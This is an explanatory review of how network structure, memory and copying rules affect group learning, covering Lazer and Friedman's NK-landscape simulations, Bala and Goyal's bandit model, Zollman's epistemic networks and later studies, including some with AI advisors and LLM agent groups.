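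Errors in copying also kept the group more varied and led to better solutions in the long run. Suppose a player gets each digit wrong with probability 1%. A copy of 20 digits then contains at least one error 18% of the time, so when 99 players copy the same solution, about 18 of them end up with a slightly different one. Most of these faulty copies score lower, and the players holding them copy again in the next round. But about one copy in 60 has exactly two errors, and changing two digits at once can take a player to a better solution even when either change alone would lower its score. This benefit ends once all players hold the same solution, because nobody copies anymore.

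### How long the group has

The most efficient network does best if the group has to stop after a few rounds, and the least efficient does best if it has many. For intermediate periods, Lazer and Friedman found an inverted U, in which moderately connected groups did best. By then the densest groups had already settled on a mediocre solution, while the sparsest had found good solutions that most of their members did not yet know about. On a line of 100 people, a discovery at one end needs 99 rounds to reach the other.

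In one sentence of the article's discussion, Lazer and Friedman reverse the two effects, crediting the efficient network with the long-run advantage and the inefficient one with the short-run advantage. This is evidently a slip, since in their results, their abstract and the abstract of the 2005 version, the efficient network does better in the short run and worse in the long run.

Lazer and Friedman's curves show how good the players' solutions are at each moment, not their accumulated payoff. If players receive a payoff in every round, as in a bandit problem, the line network must first make up what it lost before the curves crossed, so its total overtakes the complete network's some time after round 18. Solution quality at the deadline matters to a company that needs one good design by then, whereas the payoff in every round matters to farmers who live on each year's harvest.

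### Simple problems and the authors' limits

When Lazer and Friedman set K to 0, the line lost its long-run advantage. There is only one peak, so copying cannot lead a player away from it, and the complete network gets there sooner. A lone player that starts with ten of the 20 digits wrong needs about 59 rounds on average to correct them all, because it picks digits at random and increasingly often picks one that is already right. A hundred players that share every improvement need far fewer rounds.

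At the other extreme, with K near 19, a neighbour's good solution doesn't indicate where a better one might be. Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, reran the model for every K from 0 to 19 and found a clear advantage for the line only at intermediate difficulty. The field's common summary now, for example in Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, is that dense networks suit smooth problems and less efficient networks suit rugged ones.

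Lazer and Friedman limited their case against communication to what they called parallel problem solving, in which many similar players work on the same complex problem and one player's success takes nothing away from another's. Rival firms don't fit this description well, because a firm that has found a good solution has a reason to hide it. Neither do teams that divide a problem into parts, because their members need one another's results to make any progress.

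The model also holds fixed several things that people can change. The network stays the same, although real people seek out those who are doing well, which tends to turn a scattered network into one with hubs. Players cannot choose to wait for others to do the searching. All players also follow the same rule, and which network wins depends on that rule. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) also found that inefficient networks did better when players copied their best contact, but they found the reverse when players copied the most common solution among their contacts.

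The landscape itself never changes, and its scores contain no noise, so a player who forgets everything except its best solution loses little.

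## What difference does it make to keep the full history or only the best action?

A player who keeps only the best solution loses little when payoffs are fixed, but can end up worse off than a player with no memory when payoffs are noisy.

### What each player keeps

Bala and Goyal's player needs to remember only her current beliefs, which summarize the full history. If there are ten crops and each may be good or bad, her beliefs are ten probabilities, one for each crop. She has an opinion about every action, including those she is not taking. Lazer and Friedman's player remembers only one solution and its score, and has no opinion about any other.

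| | Full-history rule | Best-action rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the player holds | A belief about every action | One solution and its score |
| When the player switches | Another action looks better on all the evidence so far | A neighbour's solution or a one-digit change has a higher score |
| Effect of a bad result | Lowers her opinion of the action and may make her leave it | None, because the player keeps its old solution |
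| Return to a dropped action | Possible if neighbours' results revive her opinion of it | Only by finding or copying it again |

The two models differ in more than memory, so their results alone cannot show what effect the retention rule has. Payoffs are noisy in Bala and Goyal's model and fixed in Lazer and Friedman's. Bala and Goyal's players have a few actions and can take any of them at any time, while Lazer and Friedman's players face about a million solutions and can move only by copying or by changing one digit. Bala and Goyal's players must also use a round to try an action and accept whatever payoff it gives, while Lazer and Friedman's players can test a change without giving up any payoff.

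Whether a player explores depends more on being able to test a solution before adopting it than on memory. Suppose a Bala and Goyal player faces the landscape with 20 components and K = 5, and the best solution she has seen has a raw score of 0.66. Changing one digit redraws six of the 20 table entries on average, so if that score is all she knows, she expects a neighbouring solution to score 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.61. Because she is myopic, she would stay at 0.66 for ever, even with a perfect memory, while Lazer and Friedman's forgetful players kept improving.

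### Fixed payoffs

If one try reveals a solution's exact score, a player that remembers only the best solution it has seen knows the best choice so far just as well as a player that remembers everything. But the first player loses its record of failed trials and of other good solutions from which it could start a search.

Remembering failed trials helps most when a player searches alone. Suppose only one of the 20 possible flips improves its solution. A player that picks flips at random and forgets the failures needs 20 tries on average to find it, while one that remembers them needs 10.5. At a local peak, the forgetful player takes about 72 rounds on average to test all 20 flips, and it cannot tell when it has finished. Remembering failures hardly matters on a complete network. If 100 players hold the same solution and each tests a random flip, any given flip has a 99.4% chance of being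 tested in that round.

In the complete network, players instead abandon their starting points. In the earlier example with three players, C gave up 110, which was one flip from the best solution, to copy A's 000, and the group never left 000.

A player with a full record could escape 000. Once the group had tried every flip of 000, it would know that 100, 010 and 001 all score 3. It could then go back to 110, the second-best solution on record. Two of the three flips of 110 give 100 and 010, which it would already know score only 3, so the only flip left to try would give 111.

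On the large landscape, 100 players on a complete network see 100 starting solutions in the first round and keep only the best. If they kept the full list, they could climb from the best solution, then return to the second best and climb again. They would get several separate climbs, as players on a line do because solutions spread slowly there, but without having to search in different places at once.

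To behave this way, players would need both memory and a rule that sends them back to a solution worse than their current one. Neither Lazer and Friedman's rule nor myopic choice in general would send them back. If they can test changes to the old solution while still earning the score of the current one, they lose only time by going back.

### Noisy payoffs

When payoffs are random, a rule that keeps the best result can settle on an action that paid well only by chance. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The safe action is better, since the risky one averages 0.4. One player remembers the best single payoff she has seen from each action, while another remembers the average.

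| Trials of the risky action seen | Chance that the best payoff favours the risky action | Chance that the average favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 17% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2% |

This is an illustration, not a result of either paper. Lazer and Friedman's scores contain no luck, so their players never meet the problem.

The best payoff ever seen can rise but never fall, so after a single success the player takes the risky action in every round, however many failures follow, and loses 0.1 a round on average. More evidence makes her more likely to be wrong, because each extra trial is another chance of a lucky success.

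Extra neighbours do the same harm. If ten players on a complete network each try the risky action once, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeds and everyone copies it. On a line, news of the success moves only one player further in each direction every round, but it still reaches everybody because nobody ever sees a payoff above 1 to replace it. The line delays the mistake, so players lose less payoff, but it does not prevent it.

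### Bad news and good news

Bala and Goyal's groups fail by abandoning a good action after misleading bad news, which nobody then produces the evidence to correct.

Lazer and Friedman's groups fail by settling too early on a good solution. Their information is accurate, since the solution each agent copies is better than its current one.

Evidence that reaches many players at once therefore protects a large group of Bala and Goyal's players who all act together, because the average of many results is rarely far off, but it makes Lazer and Friedman's players drop every solution except one.

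The best-payoff player in the noisy example fails differently, because a high payoff misleads her about the risky action and she never revises her view. A full-history player would avoid this mistake, since each later failure would lower her estimate of that action. She could still make the opposite mistake and abandon a better action after a run of failures.

### Copying without a record

A player could avoid relying on an old lucky result by forgetting past results and comparing only the latest ones. Economists have studied such players in some detail.

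Ellison and Fudenberg (1993), in *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*, modelled players who choose between two technologies based on their neighbours' current experience. The players ignore past data, including their own, though they may give some weight to how popular each technology is. In one version they sit along a line and observe everyone within a certain distance, and that distance affects how well the group chooses and how quickly it settles.

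*Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995) finds that players are more likely to all end up making the same choice when they communicate less. A player who asks only one or two people will often hear about a single technology, which makes it hard for a rarer one to stay in use.

Bala and Goyal described their model as complementary to Ellison and Fudenberg's work. Ellison and Fudenberg varied the weight on popularity and the number of people a player hears from, while Bala and Goyal varied starting beliefs and networks. Comparing the two sets of results therefore does not isolate the effect of memory either.

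Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked which rule a player without a memory should use. Each player takes an action, sees the action and payoff of one other player, and chooses the next action by comparing only that payoff and their own. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever payoffs the actions yield and whichever players are using them.

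An obvious rule is to copy the other player whenever she did better. Schlag showed that this rule works if the actions' payoffs differ only in their averages. It can fail when one action's payoffs vary more than another's.

Suppose the safe payoff in the example above is 0.3 instead of 0.5, while the risky action still pays 1 with probability 0.4. The risky action is now better on average, but it still pays less than the safe one in 60% of single comparisons. A player on the safe action who meets a risky player therefore switches 40% of the time, and a player on the risky action who meets a safe player switches 60% of the time. In a very large population where players meet at random, the share taking the risky action falls from 90% to 10% in about 22 rounds and keeps falling towards zero.

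Schlag's remedy, proportional imitation, is to copy a player who did better with a probability proportional to how much better she did. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that probability can be the difference between the two payoffs. A safe player earning 0.3 who meets a successful risky player then switches with probability 0.7. Risky players succeed with probability 0.4, so the chance that a safe player switches when she meets a risky one is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A risky player who has just failed switches to the safe action with probability 0.3, so the chance of a switch in the other direction is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The net switching rate of 0.10 toward the risky action equals the difference between the two average payoffs. The population now moves toward the better action, and the risky action's share rises from 10% to 90% in about 44 rounds.

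It works because the gap between two players' chances of copying each other is proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Players see only single payoffs, but on average this gap is a fixed multiple of the difference between the two actions' average payoffs. Schlag proved that any rule that meets his standard must have this property. Such a rule must also involve only copying, because an action the player has not seen might be the worst. Unless it leaves average payoffs unchanged, it needs known upper and lower limits on payoffs, since a switching probability cannot exceed 1.

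The four rules give different answers to the two versions of the example:

| Rule | Safe action pays 0.5 (safe is better) | Safe action pays 0.3 (risky is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best single payoff ever seen | Risky | Risky |
| Copy anyone who did better last time | Safe | Safe |
| Proportional imitation | Safe | Risky |
| Compare averages over a long record | Safe | Risky |

The best-payoff player responds only to an action's highest possible payoff, and the player who copies anyone who did better responds only to how often the action does better. Proportional imitation gets both cases right without keeping any record, but only for the population as a whole. Individuals keep switching back and forth while the share of players using the better action slowly grows.

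A player can do equally well on average without seeing the other's payoff. Schlag describes a rule under which she switches to the action of whoever she meets, with a probability that depends only on how badly she herself did. It produces the same average improvement as proportional imitation, but with much more switching. In the example, a safe player who meets a risky one switches 70% of the time, compared with 28% under proportional imitation. *Which one should I imitate?* extends the analysis to players who observe two others, and the best rule is again a variant of proportional imitation.

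When every payoff is either a success or a failure, a better result always exceeds a worse one by 1, so copying anyone who did better is the same as proportional imitation. The lone player's problem has such payoffs, with a safe action that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose linked players compare their latest results one pair at a time, and a player who failed copies a partner who succeeded. If one uses the new action and the other uses the safe one, the new action gains a user with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and loses one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So 60% of changes are gains, just as 60% of the lone player's trials are successes. In a large group, the chance that the new action dies out is therefore (2/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of players who start with it. That is 67% for one player, 13% for five and under 2% for ten.

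The odds of a gain are the same whichever two linked players meet, so the group has the same chance of ending on the better action on any connected network. The network affects only how long the group takes to settle.

Similarly, if players on an infinite line each start with one of the two actions at random, watch both neighbours and change only after a failure, everyone ends up on the better action with probability 1. The same happens if they instead compare the average results in their neighbourhood, provided that the better action is sufficiently better.

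Players who keep only the best action can do better than a lone player with a full history, who gives up the better action 44% of the time. They have no beliefs, so they can't become pessimistic about the new action, and a player on the safe action who fails is always ready to try something that has just worked for somebody else. But because they only copy, they lose an action completely once nobody is using it. A full-history player still has an opinion about an action that everyone has dropped, although if she is myopic and the opinion is low, she won't try it.

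### How long a memory

A player can also remember only a few recent rounds. Suppose the lone player, who starts 65% confident in the new action, keeps that starting opinion but remembers only her last two rounds. She stops after two failures in a row, as before. One round later, she has forgotten the older failure, her confidence is back to 55%, and she tries again.

If the new action succeeds 60% of the time, the forgetful player tries it 8.75 times on average between stops of one round each. She spends about 10% of her rounds on the safe action and loses about 10 successes per 1,000 rounds, compared with an average of 44 for the full-history player. But if the new action succeeds only 40% of the time, the forgetful player never gives it up for good. She takes it in 82% of rounds and loses 82 successes per 1,000 rounds, while the full-history player loses about one success in total before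 she abandons the new action.

Forgetting is thus a crude form of exploration, because it makes a player repeat trials she would avoid with a good memory. Whether this helps depends on how likely the abandoned action is to be good. A player whose 65% confidence is accurate would lose about 35 successes per 1,000 rounds with the two-round memory and 29 with the full one.

Lamberson's *Social Learning in Social Networks* models many players who decide whether to use a new technology by combining their starting beliefs with the payoffs that they and their neighbours received in the last round. In an extension, players can look further back. Lamberson found that remembering more rounds has much the same effect as having more neighbours.

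In one of Lamberson's examples, the new technology has an average payoff of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the old one has a payoff of 0. The average player starts out expecting a payoff of −3 from the new one, so only about one in a thousand tries it at first. Each player has four neighbours and remembers one round. More than 97% of the new technology's payoffs are positive, but its use stays near zero because too few people try it for the rest to hear about those payoffs. If the share of users rose above 26%, it would keep rising to about 99%.

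We can estimate the effect of a longer memory by counting each remembered round as another set of four neighbours in Lamberson's formula.

| Rounds remembered | Share of users needed for the technology to take off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 7 or more | The initial one in a thousand is enough |

A longer memory does not always help. Suppose the new technology pays only 0.2 more than the old one on average, again with a standard deviation of 1, and players' initial estimates of this advantage average 1, with the same spread as before. With no payoffs to go on, 84% of players would use the new technology. After seeing three payoffs each, only 79% would, because a few noisy results are enough to put off some of those who were initially right. The share rises to 86% after 20 payoffs and 98% after 100.

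Lamberson's players never all agree if their memory is finite. Some of them always see a run of bad payoffs from an action and stop using it, while others forget theirs and start again. As memory grows without limit, the results approach Bala and Goyal's, in which all players earn the same in the long run.

This comparison comes close to changing only memory, but it has two limits. Lamberson's mathematical analysis uses an approximation that tracks how many neighbours each player has but not who they are, so it cannot show whether memory matters more on a line than on a complete network. The comparison is also between short and long records, and a player who remembers a few recent rounds forgets good and bad luck alike, while one who remembers only the best result forgets only the bad.

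## Do sparser networks really do better?

Sparser networks do better in some simulations, but their advantage is often small, and several changes to the players turn it into a disadvantage. These simulations, run since 2007, test finite groups on both Bala and Goyal's kind of problem and Lazer and Friedman's. The two original models suggest that groups do better in the long run when their members see less of one another's work. Bala and Goyal's players learn the best action on an infinite line but can fail to once they all observe a Royal Family, and Lazer and Friedman's groups ended up with better solutions on a line than on a complete network.

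### Zollman's small networks

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman treated Bala and Goyal's players as scientists choosing between an established method and a new one. His opening example has four medical researchers, who start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. Only the last two try it. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result, which is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. The chance that both do is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. All four hear about both results, the most hopeful researcher's confidence falls to 46%, and nobody tries the treatment again. If she had known only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident and would have run another trial.

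Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten players on a ring, a complete network and a wheel, which is a ring in which one player is also linked to everyone else. The old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the players think the new one may succeed 49.9% of the time instead. Each player starts with a random confidence between 0 and 100% that the new method is better, and tries her preferred method 1,000 times per round. A run ends when everyone uses the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% confident that the new one is better.

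Across 10,000 runs for each network, the ring found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. The complete network also got faster as it grew, while the ring and the wheel got slower.

Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six players. Depending on the network, groups of six found the better method in 80% to 90% of runs and took an average of 200 to 1,400 rounds to do so. Density predicted success better than any other common measure, and groups with fewer links were more reliable. Inequality in the number of links per player did not correlate with success.

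This seems to conflict with the infinite line, where players can each have eight neighbours and still learn, and where the harm came from a few results that everybody saw. With six players, though, the effect of having many links is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the same results, because a network that small cannot have many links without most of its neighbourhoods overlapping.

Zollman attributed the advantage of sparse networks to their inertia. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many players changed methods in the complete six-player network as in the most reliable one. When only one player was still using the new method, she was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round if she was in the complete network, because players' confidence there tended to be closer to 50%.

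All these figures come from runs in which the new method was better. When the old method is better, every network ends up using it, and dense networks get there sooner. Players in sparse networks are slower to give up on a method, so they are less likely to abandon a good one but take longer to drop a bad one.

### When the advantage disappears

Zollman thought that the ring would beat the complete network whatever the difference between the two methods. To check this, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulation with success rates for the new method from 50.1% to 70%, 1 to 6,000 trials per round, and 4 to 100 players. The paper defines the "Zollman effect" as the ring's success rate minus the complete network's.

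With ten players and 1,000 trials per round, the effect was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. It never became negative. The reason is that 1,000 trials say very little when the methods differ by 0.1 points, and a great deal when they differ by 2.5:

| New method's success rate | Effect of an average batch of 1,000 trials on the odds that the new method is better | Chance that a batch has more failures than successes |
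|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | Multiplies them by 1.008 | 46% |
| 51% | Multiplies them by 2.2 | 25% |
| 52.5% | Multiplies them by about 150 | 5% |

In the last row, a few players' first batches are almost always enough to show which action is better, so it hardly matters who sees whose results. In the first row, the group needs more than a thousand batches to become sure, which leaves plenty of time for misleading results to sway players.

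Rosenstock and her co-authors concluded that sparse networks help only in a small part of the range, where there are few researchers, batches are small and the methods are hard to tell apart. How small that part looks depends on the batch size. The evidence from a round grows with the number of trials and with the square of the difference between the methods, so 1,000 trials at a difference of 0.1 points give a player as much evidence as ten trials at a difference of one point, or a single trial at a difference of about three. A farmer with one harvest a year from each field and crops that differ by three points learns as slowly as Zollman's scientists. A laboratory that runs a thousand trials before reporting learns that slowly only if its methods are almost equally good.

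Rosenstock and colleagues also found it odd to recommend that people share less data exactly when data are scarce. They suggested other ways to prevent a hasty decision, such as having researchers keep investigating both methods or requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops one. With these remedies, everyone can still use all the data.

### Why size protects a complete network

The Zollman effect also requires a small group. In the lone player's problem, 100 players who all start out 65% confident and act at once have less than a 2% chance of settling on the worse action, because the average of so many results is rarely far off. With ten players, there is a 17% chance that at most four succeed in the first round, in which case they all give up on the better action.

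| Players on a complete network, all 65% confident | Chance of giving up after round one | Chance of ever giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 10 | 17% | 27% |
| 100 | 1.7% | Less than 2% |

Zollman's players have random starting opinions, which give a large group a further advantage. Everyone on a complete network sees the same evidence, so the last player to give up the new method is the one who started most confident in it. If she started at 90%, her odds were nine to one, and the evidence must favour the wrong answer by a factor of nine to make her stop. Like the gambler's money in a fair game, that factor starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches nine is at most one in nine.

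In a larger group, the most confident player is likely to be more confident. Averaging over random starting opinions for N players gives

chance that a complete network fails ≤ (1 − 2^(1−N)) / (N − 1)

| Players | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible failure rate | 29% | 19% | 11% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The simulations agree with this limit. Six-player networks succeeded at least 80% of the time, and Rosenstock and her co-authors found that a complete network of 100 players failed in 0.88% of runs. The table also gives an upper limit on the Zollman effect, whatever the methods' success rates and the number of trials, because no network can do better than never failing. Ten players can gain at most 11 percentage points by sharing less, and 100 players can gain at most one.

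With 100 players, the ring succeeded in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, against 20 for the complete network. If a ring player spends only a tenth of that time on the worse method, she loses about 200 successes, at one expected success per round. Players in the complete network lose 0.0088 successes per round on average because of its occasional failures, so the ring would need more than 22,000 rounds, each with 1,000 trials per player, to make up its loss.

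A complete network is therefore usually a better choice than a ring for large groups of Bala and Goyal's players, even though the ring's risk also falls as the group grows.

### Stubborn players and players who explore

Zollman returned to the model in 2010 with players who consider every possible success rate, not just two. Their starting opinions are Beta priors, like those in the queue, each equivalent to some number of imaginary trials. When the priors were equivalent to only a few trials, the ring again did best and the complete network worst.

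Zollman then made the players more stubborn. When the limits on their imaginary successes and failures reached 7,000 each, the average starting opinion carried as much weight as seven rounds of a player's own trials. At such extremes the ranking of the networks reversed, and the complete network became by far the most reliable. Stubborn players don't give up a method after a few bad rounds, so they no longer need protection from one another's bad luck. They need a lot of evidence to change a wrong opinion, and groups on a ring often hadn't received enough to agree after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure.

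The ranking of sparse and dense networks also reverses when players experiment. In a 2016 study, Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman put eight players on a ring or a complete network. One action always pays zero, and the other pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9, so a single try of the better action pays less than zero 46% of the time. Each player usually takes the action with the higher average so far, but with a fixed probability takes the other one.

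When Rosenstock and her co-authors reran this model for 1,000 rounds, with 50 trials per player per round, players on the ring earned more than players on the complete network if they explored 5% of the time. At 35%, players on the complete network earned more. A group whose members keep experimenting never abandons the better action for good, so the network matters mainly for spreading the results. Both differences shrank when the better action paid more on average or its payoffs varied less.

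Rosenstock and her co-authors also mention a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some players try only to win the others over to their own view, instead of trying to learn. Well-connected networks did better in that model too.

### Copying the best or copying the majority

On rugged problems, the copying rule matters more than anything else that researchers have varied. Barkoczi and Galesic had 100 players search NK landscapes for 200 steps, mainly with 15 components and K = 7. They compared ten networks, one complete and nine in which every player had 19 neighbours. Those nine had the same number of links, arranged differently.

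In each step, a player looked at three of its contacts, chosen at random. Under one rule, it picked the solution of the contact with the highest score. Under the other, it picked the most common solution among the three, or none if all three differed. The player adopted the picked solution only if that solution scored higher than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own.

The players who copied the best did better on networks that spread information slowly, as in Lazer and Friedman's original result, while those who copied the majority did better on networks that spread it fast. The correlation between a network's diameter (the longest of its shortest paths) and its final score was 0.83 when players copied the best and −0.77 when they copied the majority, although several networks had the same diameter.

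The majority rule delays copying at the start, when almost all solutions differ. With 15 digits there are 32,768 solutions, so the chance that two of three random ones match is about one in 11,000, and nearly everybody begins by searching alone. A new solution then spreads slowly even if it is the best one around. If players see a random three of the others, the chance that they pick it in a given step is:

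| Share of players who already hold the solution | Copying the best of three | Copying the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

Under the majority rule, a solution usually becomes common only if several players have climbed to it independently, which favours peaks that can be reached from many starting points. Because this rule is already slow, a network that also spreads information slowly can keep good solutions from reaching most of the group. Copying the best player spreads solutions faster, so any delay has to come from the network.

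The majority rule with samples of three produced better final solutions than copying the best on all ten networks. It also did better with samples of three than with samples of nine, which let players agree sooner. On the single-peaked landscape, all the rules found the best solution, and copying the best was fastest.

Barkoczi and Galesic's players copy the majority without feeling pressure to agree with it, since they never accept a popular solution that is worse than their own. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) describes a bandit model in which such pressure makes the group less likely to agree on the better action.

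### Copying less often, or only in part

Lazer and Friedman found that groups did better in the long run when players looked at one another less often. A footnote in Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, confirms this for 100 players on random networks, searching for solutions with 20 components. The players copied their best neighbour in either 10% or 20% of rounds and otherwise searched alone. Those who copied in 20% of rounds improved faster but ended with worse solutions.

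Their main question was what happens when the same players can also consult an AI system. In the simplest version, the system finds the player with the best solution in the whole group and recommends ten of that player's 20 digits. This is like giving everyone a link to the current leader that carries only half of the leader's solution.

The system helped when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent and players used it moderately. When the halves depended on each other, the recommended half often didn't fit the rest of the player's solution, and frequent use harmed the group. The system helped most when players could change only five digits on their own. When they could change 15, its early gains often turned into losses by the time the group agreed.

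Another version recommended changing whichever of the ten digits would most improve the player's own solution. Players with different solutions then received different advice, and the group did better over a wider range of problems. Information from a central source therefore has the effect of a denser network when it sends everybody the same solution, but need not when the advice differs between players.

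Players can also copy only part of a solution. Smaldino and his co-authors describe an NK model in which a player copies each digit of another's solution with some probability and otherwise keeps its own. Final solutions kept improving as the chance of failing to copy a digit rose to 50%, the highest value in the study. At 50%, a player whose solution differs from another's in ten digits adopts about five of them and has a 0.1% chance of making an exact copy. Most copying then produces a new mixture of the two solutions, so players explore new solutions as well as spread existing ones.

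### Moderate connections and larger groups

Some intermediate amount of communication may be best if too much makes groups agree too early and too little keeps good solutions from spreading. Simulations outside the two main models often show both problems. *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) simulates foragers who learn from others within a certain distance. When that distance is short, they split into separate groups that learn little from one another. When it is long, they quickly form a single group and converge too early on the same places.

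In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, groups can discover new cultural traits and raise their level. As players on random networks got more neighbours, the average level rose to a plateau, while the number of different traits fell steadily. On complete networks, the highest average payoff grew with the logarithm of group size, so going from 100 players to 1,000 raised it only as much as going from ten to 100.

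Hemmatian and colleagues report that a network that gains links over time can outperform any fixed one, because its members search independently at first and pool their findings later. Such a network can behave like Lazer and Friedman's line in the early rounds and like their complete network in the last ones.

The best density also depends on the task. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) simulates teams of eight. Sparse links helped when a team needed different ideas, as in a negotiation where members could settle too soon on a poor compromise, while dense links helped when the team had to combine information its members already had.

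### Counting every round or only the last

How the networks rank also depends on when researchers measure the result. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested groups of 16 AI language models that had 15 rounds to search a map of about 10,000 points for the highest payoff. Each model saw all the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The eight networks, which Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had designed for an experiment with people, all have 24 links, but their average path lengths range from 2.2 to 3.9.

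By default, the models made almost no use of being a group at the start, because in 7,677 of 7,680 cases their first choice was the exact centre of the map. Path length had no clear effect on their payoffs in this condition. When they were given one extra sentence of instruction, to make a random first choice, groups with shorter paths earned more over the 15 rounds. The same was true of two types of statistical search program that the researchers used for comparison.

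For the models with random first choices, going from the longest paths to the shortest raised scores by only about 2.3 points out of 100, while the extra sentence raised them by 9.4. In the last round, path length no longer made a difference for any of the groups. There was also no sign that longer paths did better on the more rugged maps.

This is weaker evidence against Lazer and Friedman than it seems, because a total over 15 rounds favors networks that improve quickly, and their line network also trailed the complete network until about round 18. But the equal payoffs in the last round do count against them, since by then most groups had gathered in one area of the map and the long-path groups had not found a better one.

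### What reverses the order

The table sets out the main differences between these simulations.

| Study | Payoffs | Players | Rule | Time | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zollman | Noisy, 1,000 trials a round | 3 to 10 | Full-history rule | Until agreement | Sparse |
| Rosenstock and colleagues | Noisy, 1 to 6,000 trials a round | 4 to 100 | Full-history rule | Until agreement | Sparse if evidence is scarce, otherwise no difference |
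| Zollman's 2010 study, very stubborn players | Noisy, 1,000 trials a round | 7 | Full-history rule | 10,000 rounds | Complete |
| Rosenstock and colleagues, exploring players | Noisy, 50 trials a round | 8 | Highest average, with some random choices | 1,000 rounds | Ring at 5% exploration, complete at 35% |
| Barkoczi and Galesic, copying the best | Fixed | 100 | Best of three contacts, or a one-digit change | 200 steps | Slow |
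| Barkoczi and Galesic, copying the majority | Fixed | 100 | Commonest of three, or a one-digit change | 200 steps | Fast |
| He and colleagues | Fixed | 16 | Language model that sees neighbours' full histories | 15 rounds | Fast for total payoff, no difference in the last round |

In these studies, noise and group size changed the size of the sparse network's advantage but did not reverse it. Rosenstock and her co-authors varied both and found no case in which the complete network beat the ring, as long as the players were myopic and used Bayes' rule.

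Fast networks did better than slow ones when players were very stubborn, explored often or copied the majority. Such players keep alternatives in use without help from the network, so a slow network only adds unnecessary delay. A short time horizon also favours fast networks, even with players who would do better on slow ones in the long run.

### Is diversity the common cause?

Smaldino and colleagues argue that these results have a single explanation, which Zollman had called transient diversity. A group does well if its members pursue different solutions for a while and then agree. They list eight ways to prolong the period of diversity, including sparse networks, infrequent contact, imperfect copying, stubbornness and varied starting points. They claim that anything that prolongs it improves the group's final solution, though the group takes longer to reach it. They except problems simple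 enough for individuals to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting interests.

The account explains why the benefits of the remedies don't add together. Zollman's ring and his stubborn players each kept the group diverse long enough to help, but together they kept it diverse for so long that it often failed to agree. Smaldino and his co-authors likewise cite several studies in which fast networks did better because something else already kept the group diverse.

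Diversity explains the effect of group size in Bala and Goyal's model less well. When all the players on a complete network start out 65% confident in the new action, they always share the same beliefs and make the same choice, so there is no diversity. Yet the risk of abandoning the better action is 27% with ten players and less than 2% with 100. The larger group is safer only because each round gives it more evidence. Smaldino and his co-authors don't claim that diversity is the only thing that helps, but in a bandit problem it matters mainly because it keeps somebody trying the uncertain action.

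Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by counting the digits in which each pair of players differed and adding up the averages over time. The AI system that gave everyone the leader's digits reduced this total by 25% on average. The reduction was large when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent, but moderate use of the system also improved the final solutions in that case. A fall in diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that a group has settled too early, because the group may be quickly finding something good.

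The players who preserve diversity may not be the ones who gain from it. Smaldino and his co-authors describe a bandit model in which a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group uses everybody's. The dominant group has less evidence, so its members disagree for longer and keep trying different actions. The marginalised group sees all those trials and is more likely to end up on the better action than it would be without the bias, while the dominant group is less likely to.

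## What have experiments with people found?

In a simulation, the best network depends on how the researcher makes players copy and explore. People in experiments mostly decide for themselves how to do this, while the researcher fixes who sees whom. Most of the groups described here had three to 20 members, who worked at computers. Some groups did better when information spread slowly, and others when it spread fast.

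### Searching where any guess is allowed

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers. A hidden rule scored each guess, and players could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Some rules produced scores with a single peak, and others produced several peaks.

Networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, while networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed a lot. This agrees with Lazer and Friedman's simulation, in which fast networks did better on simple problems and slow ones on complex problems.

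In another of their experiments, group members tended to converge on similar guesses even though a different guess was just as good. Bala and Goyal's farmers do the same when they all see one another and both crops are good. Converging did not hurt these groups, but it would hurt a group if the neglected option were better.

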